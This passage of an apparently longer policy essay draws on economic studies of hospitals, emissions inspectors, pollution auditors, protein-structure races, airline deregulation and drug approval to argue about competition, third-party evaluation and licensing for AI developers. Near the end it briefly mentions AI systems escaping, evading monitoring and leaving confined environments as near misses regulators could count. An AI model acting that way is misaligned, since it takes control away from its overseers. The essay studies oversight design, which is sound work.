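Several things changed between the two periods, so the studies can't show how much of the reversal came from fixed prices and how much from better information. A fixed price can also be too low. Cooper and colleagues cite a Californian study in which competition increased deaths from heart attacks, apparently because the government's health insurance programme for older people paid hospitals too little for treating them. Bevan and Skellern questioned whether the English evidence justified extending competition further.

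A company buying access to an AI model can judge price and capability far more easily than safety, which puts it in much the same position as a purchaser of hospital care in the 1990s. If developers respond as those hospitals did, they will improve what customers can see and spend less on what they can't. A minimum safety standard could stop developers from competing by offering cheaper but less safe models, as the fixed price did for cheaper but worse hospital care.

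The later results also offer some support for a race to the top. Few people choose a hospital during a heart attack, so hospitals weren't competing directly for those patients. They probably became better managed overall. Similarly, a developer that improves its security to please business customers could make its most dangerous models harder to steal. But better management alone would not make a developer slow its research, because customers want the next model sooner.

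### Inspectors who need customers

Safety rules depend on someone checking whether companies obey them. In New York, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. The state sets the price of a test, so garages can't compete on it, and most drivers want to pass. Drivers are 11 per cent less likely to return the next year to a garage that failed them, and a garage can earn far more from a regular customer's repairs than from the test.

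*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. The average pass rate was 93 per cent, and each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's rate by about 0.09 percentage points. This means each extra competitor led a garage to pass roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. If no garage had had a rival that close, cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests.

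Neighbouring garages could also have higher pass rates because they serve different cars or learn tricks from one another. Bennett and colleagues accounted for each car's model, age and mileage. They also looked at garages that test only their owner's vehicles, such as those of a city or a power company. These garages have no customers to lose, and did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. The researchers caution that they cannot prove competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open.

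The effect of competition depended on how easy it was to cheat. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but this also leaves the computer's own checks incomplete until they run again. Cars built between 1996 and 2000 could take the test with two checks incomplete, while newer cars were allowed only one. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones. Making a test harder to manipulate can therefore remove much of the harm from competition between inspectors.

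Raising the standard without improving the test may achieve much less. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half the cars newly at risk of failing still passed immediately.

The New York effect is small, and a study from Chile suggests this is because most New York garages already had many rivals. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) analysed more than 15 million inspections in markets where the government decides how many companies may operate. When a new competitor entered, the chance that an older car passed its full inspection at an existing company rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the pollution test alone rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, so inspectors rejected about half as many polluting cars.

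Most of the damage came when a monopoly gained its first rival, and further companies made little difference. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the rival opened, apparently because the existing company wanted a reputation for easy passes. Inspectors gave easy passes even though they risked losing their licences, and even though two companies sharing a fixed number of cars would both be better off testing honestly.

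Air pollution rose by about 20 per cent in places where a competitor had entered, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in road accidents. They suggest that drivers eventually notice bad brakes and repair them or drive more carefully, regardless of the inspection result. Drivers have less reason to repair a faulty exhaust because it mostly harms other people.

The White House accord allows AI developers to choose and pay their own evaluators. This creates a similar conflict of interest, because a developer can replace an evaluator that reports too many problems. Reputation may restrain AI evaluators more than it restrains garages, since there are few evaluators and missing a danger could ruin one. But the Chilean inspectors could lose their whole business, and competition still made them lenient.

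Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each local market to one inspector, chosen by competitive tender. Under a similar rule for AI, several developers could still compete while one body tested all their models or each company had one assigned evaluator. But a sole evaluator could become complacent or politically biased, so somebody would have to check its work.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested another solution. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and some auditors charged less than it cost to take the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned half of 473 factories to a new system with four changes:

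- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of the work.
- Another team repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory met the standard. The new system cut false passes by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. The factories then reduced their pollution, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so they could not say how much each contributed.

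A regulator could adopt all of these measures for AI. Developers would pay into a common fund, the regulator would assign evaluators, and a second team would repeat some of the evaluators' tests. This would work best for results that can be measured twice, such as how often a model resists jailbreaks. Repeating a test won't reveal a danger that both teams miss.

### Races between scientists

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish gets most of the credit. A shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, records when teams worked on each protein and how closely their finished structures fit the experimental data. These records are an unusually objective measure of whether racing made teams careless.

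Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used what scientists knew about each protein in advance to predict how many citations its structure would attract. They compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The projects at the 90th percentile were 60 per cent more likely to involve a race. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, but the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

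To test whether important proteins were simply harder to study, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to add a wide range of structures to the archive, and who cared much less about publishing first. In those groups, quality fell less as a project's importance rose. In a separate survey experiment, researchers who believed a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

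*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that scientific teams beaten to publication still received citations, but 21 per cent fewer. If scientists rush to avoid a loss of that size, AI developers may rush even if coming second would still be profitable.

Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, the equivalent of 19,000 to 55,000 repeated experiments at about $120,000 per structure. It would have been cheaper for the first team to take more time. Scientists could return to a poor structure and improve it, but it may be impossible to redo the work on an AI system that has escaped.

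The race in biology was worst for the projects scientists considered most valuable. AI developers may similarly take the most care over routine products and the least over the breakthrough they all want, such as automated AI research. Rewarding developers for things other than finishing first might also help, since scientists in the publicly funded groups had other rewards and so less reason to rush.

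### Airlines after 1978

The US Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out federal control over fares and routes but left the Federal Aviation Administration in charge of safety. It is the closest historical example of free competition under minimum safety standards. Critics feared that pressure to cut fares would lead airlines to spend less on maintenance and training.

Airline accident rates fell after deregulation. In *Airline Deregulation*, Alfred Kahn, the economist who had overseen the change while in government, reported that rates between 1979 and 1990 were 20 to 45 per cent below their averages before deregulation, depending on the measure. He also argued that cheap fares saved lives by drawing travellers out of their cars, which are much more dangerous than planes.

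Kahn was defending his own policy, but accidents did fall. Flying became safer almost everywhere, so the fall does not show that competition helped. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in *Aviation Safety* (2020) that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 750,000 in the following decade. Better aircraft and navigation would have reduced American accidents under the old rules too. American flying kept getting safer after deregulation, though deregulation might have slowed the improvement.

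Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with higher accident and incident rates, particularly among smaller airlines. An airline short of money may put off repairs, and one close to bankruptcy has less reason to protect its future reputation. Competition can therefore threaten safety by weakening some companies' finances, even while the industry's average safety record improves.

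The rules were also looser for small commuter airlines, which took over many routes to smaller towns and had a worse safety record than the large airlines. In 1995 the government required commuter airlines flying scheduled services with planes of ten or more seats to meet the large airlines' standards. A safety exemption for small AI developers could create the same kind of gap in safety.

Airlines had strong reasons of their own to be careful. A crash kills customers and crew, destroys an expensive aircraft and gets prominent news coverage, and independent federal investigators usually establish the cause. AI developers have less to fear from many of their failures, which they can keep secret for months. The airline record supports minimum safety rules backed by inspectors, public investigations and a long history of measuring what causes crashes, and AI regulators have little of this backing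 yet.

Rose's result also suggests that a regulator should watch developers' finances. A company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres and is losing customers might be the most tempted to shorten its tests, even if it was careful when it had money.

### Drug approval after 1962

Drug companies in the United States work under something close to licensing, because they may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Under a 1938 law, they had to show that a drug was safe, and they could usually sell it if the agency did not object in time. Amendments in 1962 also required good evidence that the drug worked, ended automatic approval and gave the FDA control over tests on people.

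*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that companies introduced an average of about 42 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970, after the rules became stricter. Peltzman's model, based on the earlier market, predicted no such fall. He found little sign that the rules had reduced the share of ineffective drugs, and concluded that patients had lost much more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding ineffective ones.

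Later researchers attributed less of the fall to regulation. The number of new drugs had already started to drop before 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, whose rules were less strict. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If British companies faced the same scientific difficulties, the stricter American rules would explain the remaining difference, a fall of roughly half. That is still a large effect, but much smaller than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

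Peltzman also judged a drug's value partly by whether doctors kept prescribing it. That works if doctors can soon tell a useful drug from a useless one, but many patients recover without treatment, and doctors may credit the drug. After experts reviewed drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 for the government, the FDA eventually judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, including many that doctors had kept prescribing for years.

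The best-known disaster of the period was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the American market under the older law, so its exclusion was not a result of the 1962 amendments. But its American distributor had already given samples to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly as a test, and 17 children in the United States were born with defects linked to the drug. The amendments tightened control over this kind of testing.

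AI rules that applied only when a company released a model would leave a similar gap, and would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. A licence that covered training and internal use would be closer to the drug rules after 1962.

The drug rules also show why a licensing agency may become too cautious. If it approves a harmful drug, the victims and their families know whom to blame, but most of the patients who die while it delays a good drug never learn that the drug could have saved them. An AI licensing agency would face the same uneven pressure, and the patients waiting for a cure would be just as hard to identify. Extra caution is easier to justify, though, when a mistaken approval could kill people who never used the product.

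### What carries over to AI

The incentives in these industries are similar enough to AI's to make the comparison useful. Companies improved what their customers noticed, inspectors favoured the people who paid them, and scientists hurried when being first mattered. These responses can occur with any technology, but their size depends on which one, so the 10-point rise in Chilean pass rates is not a reliable forecast for AI evaluators.

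The harm was also mostly local. Economists could compare towns with one inspector to towns with two, or hospitals with many other hospitals nearby to those with few. A catastrophe caused by one AI developer could affect everyone, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

Heart attacks and failed car inspections are common enough that a change in their rate shows up within a few years, but an AI catastrophe would be too rare for that. If a change in the rules raised the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 to 3 per cent, there would still be a 74 per cent chance of no catastrophe in the next ten years, in which case the new rules would look successful.

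Governments could also learn from their mistakes in these industries. England tried one kind of hospital competition, abandoned it and later tried another. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. Many people had died unnecessarily by then, but there was still time to change the rules. Governments might not have that chance after losing control of a powerful AI system. An overly strict AI rule is easier to correct, unless a less careful country has taken the lead in the meantime.

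Smaller failures could provide some of the missing evidence. Aviation investigators study near misses as well as crashes, and AI regulators could count how often agents leave their confined environments or evade monitoring. Regulators would have to find many of these cases themselves, because a developer that reports its failures will look more dangerous than one that doesn't.
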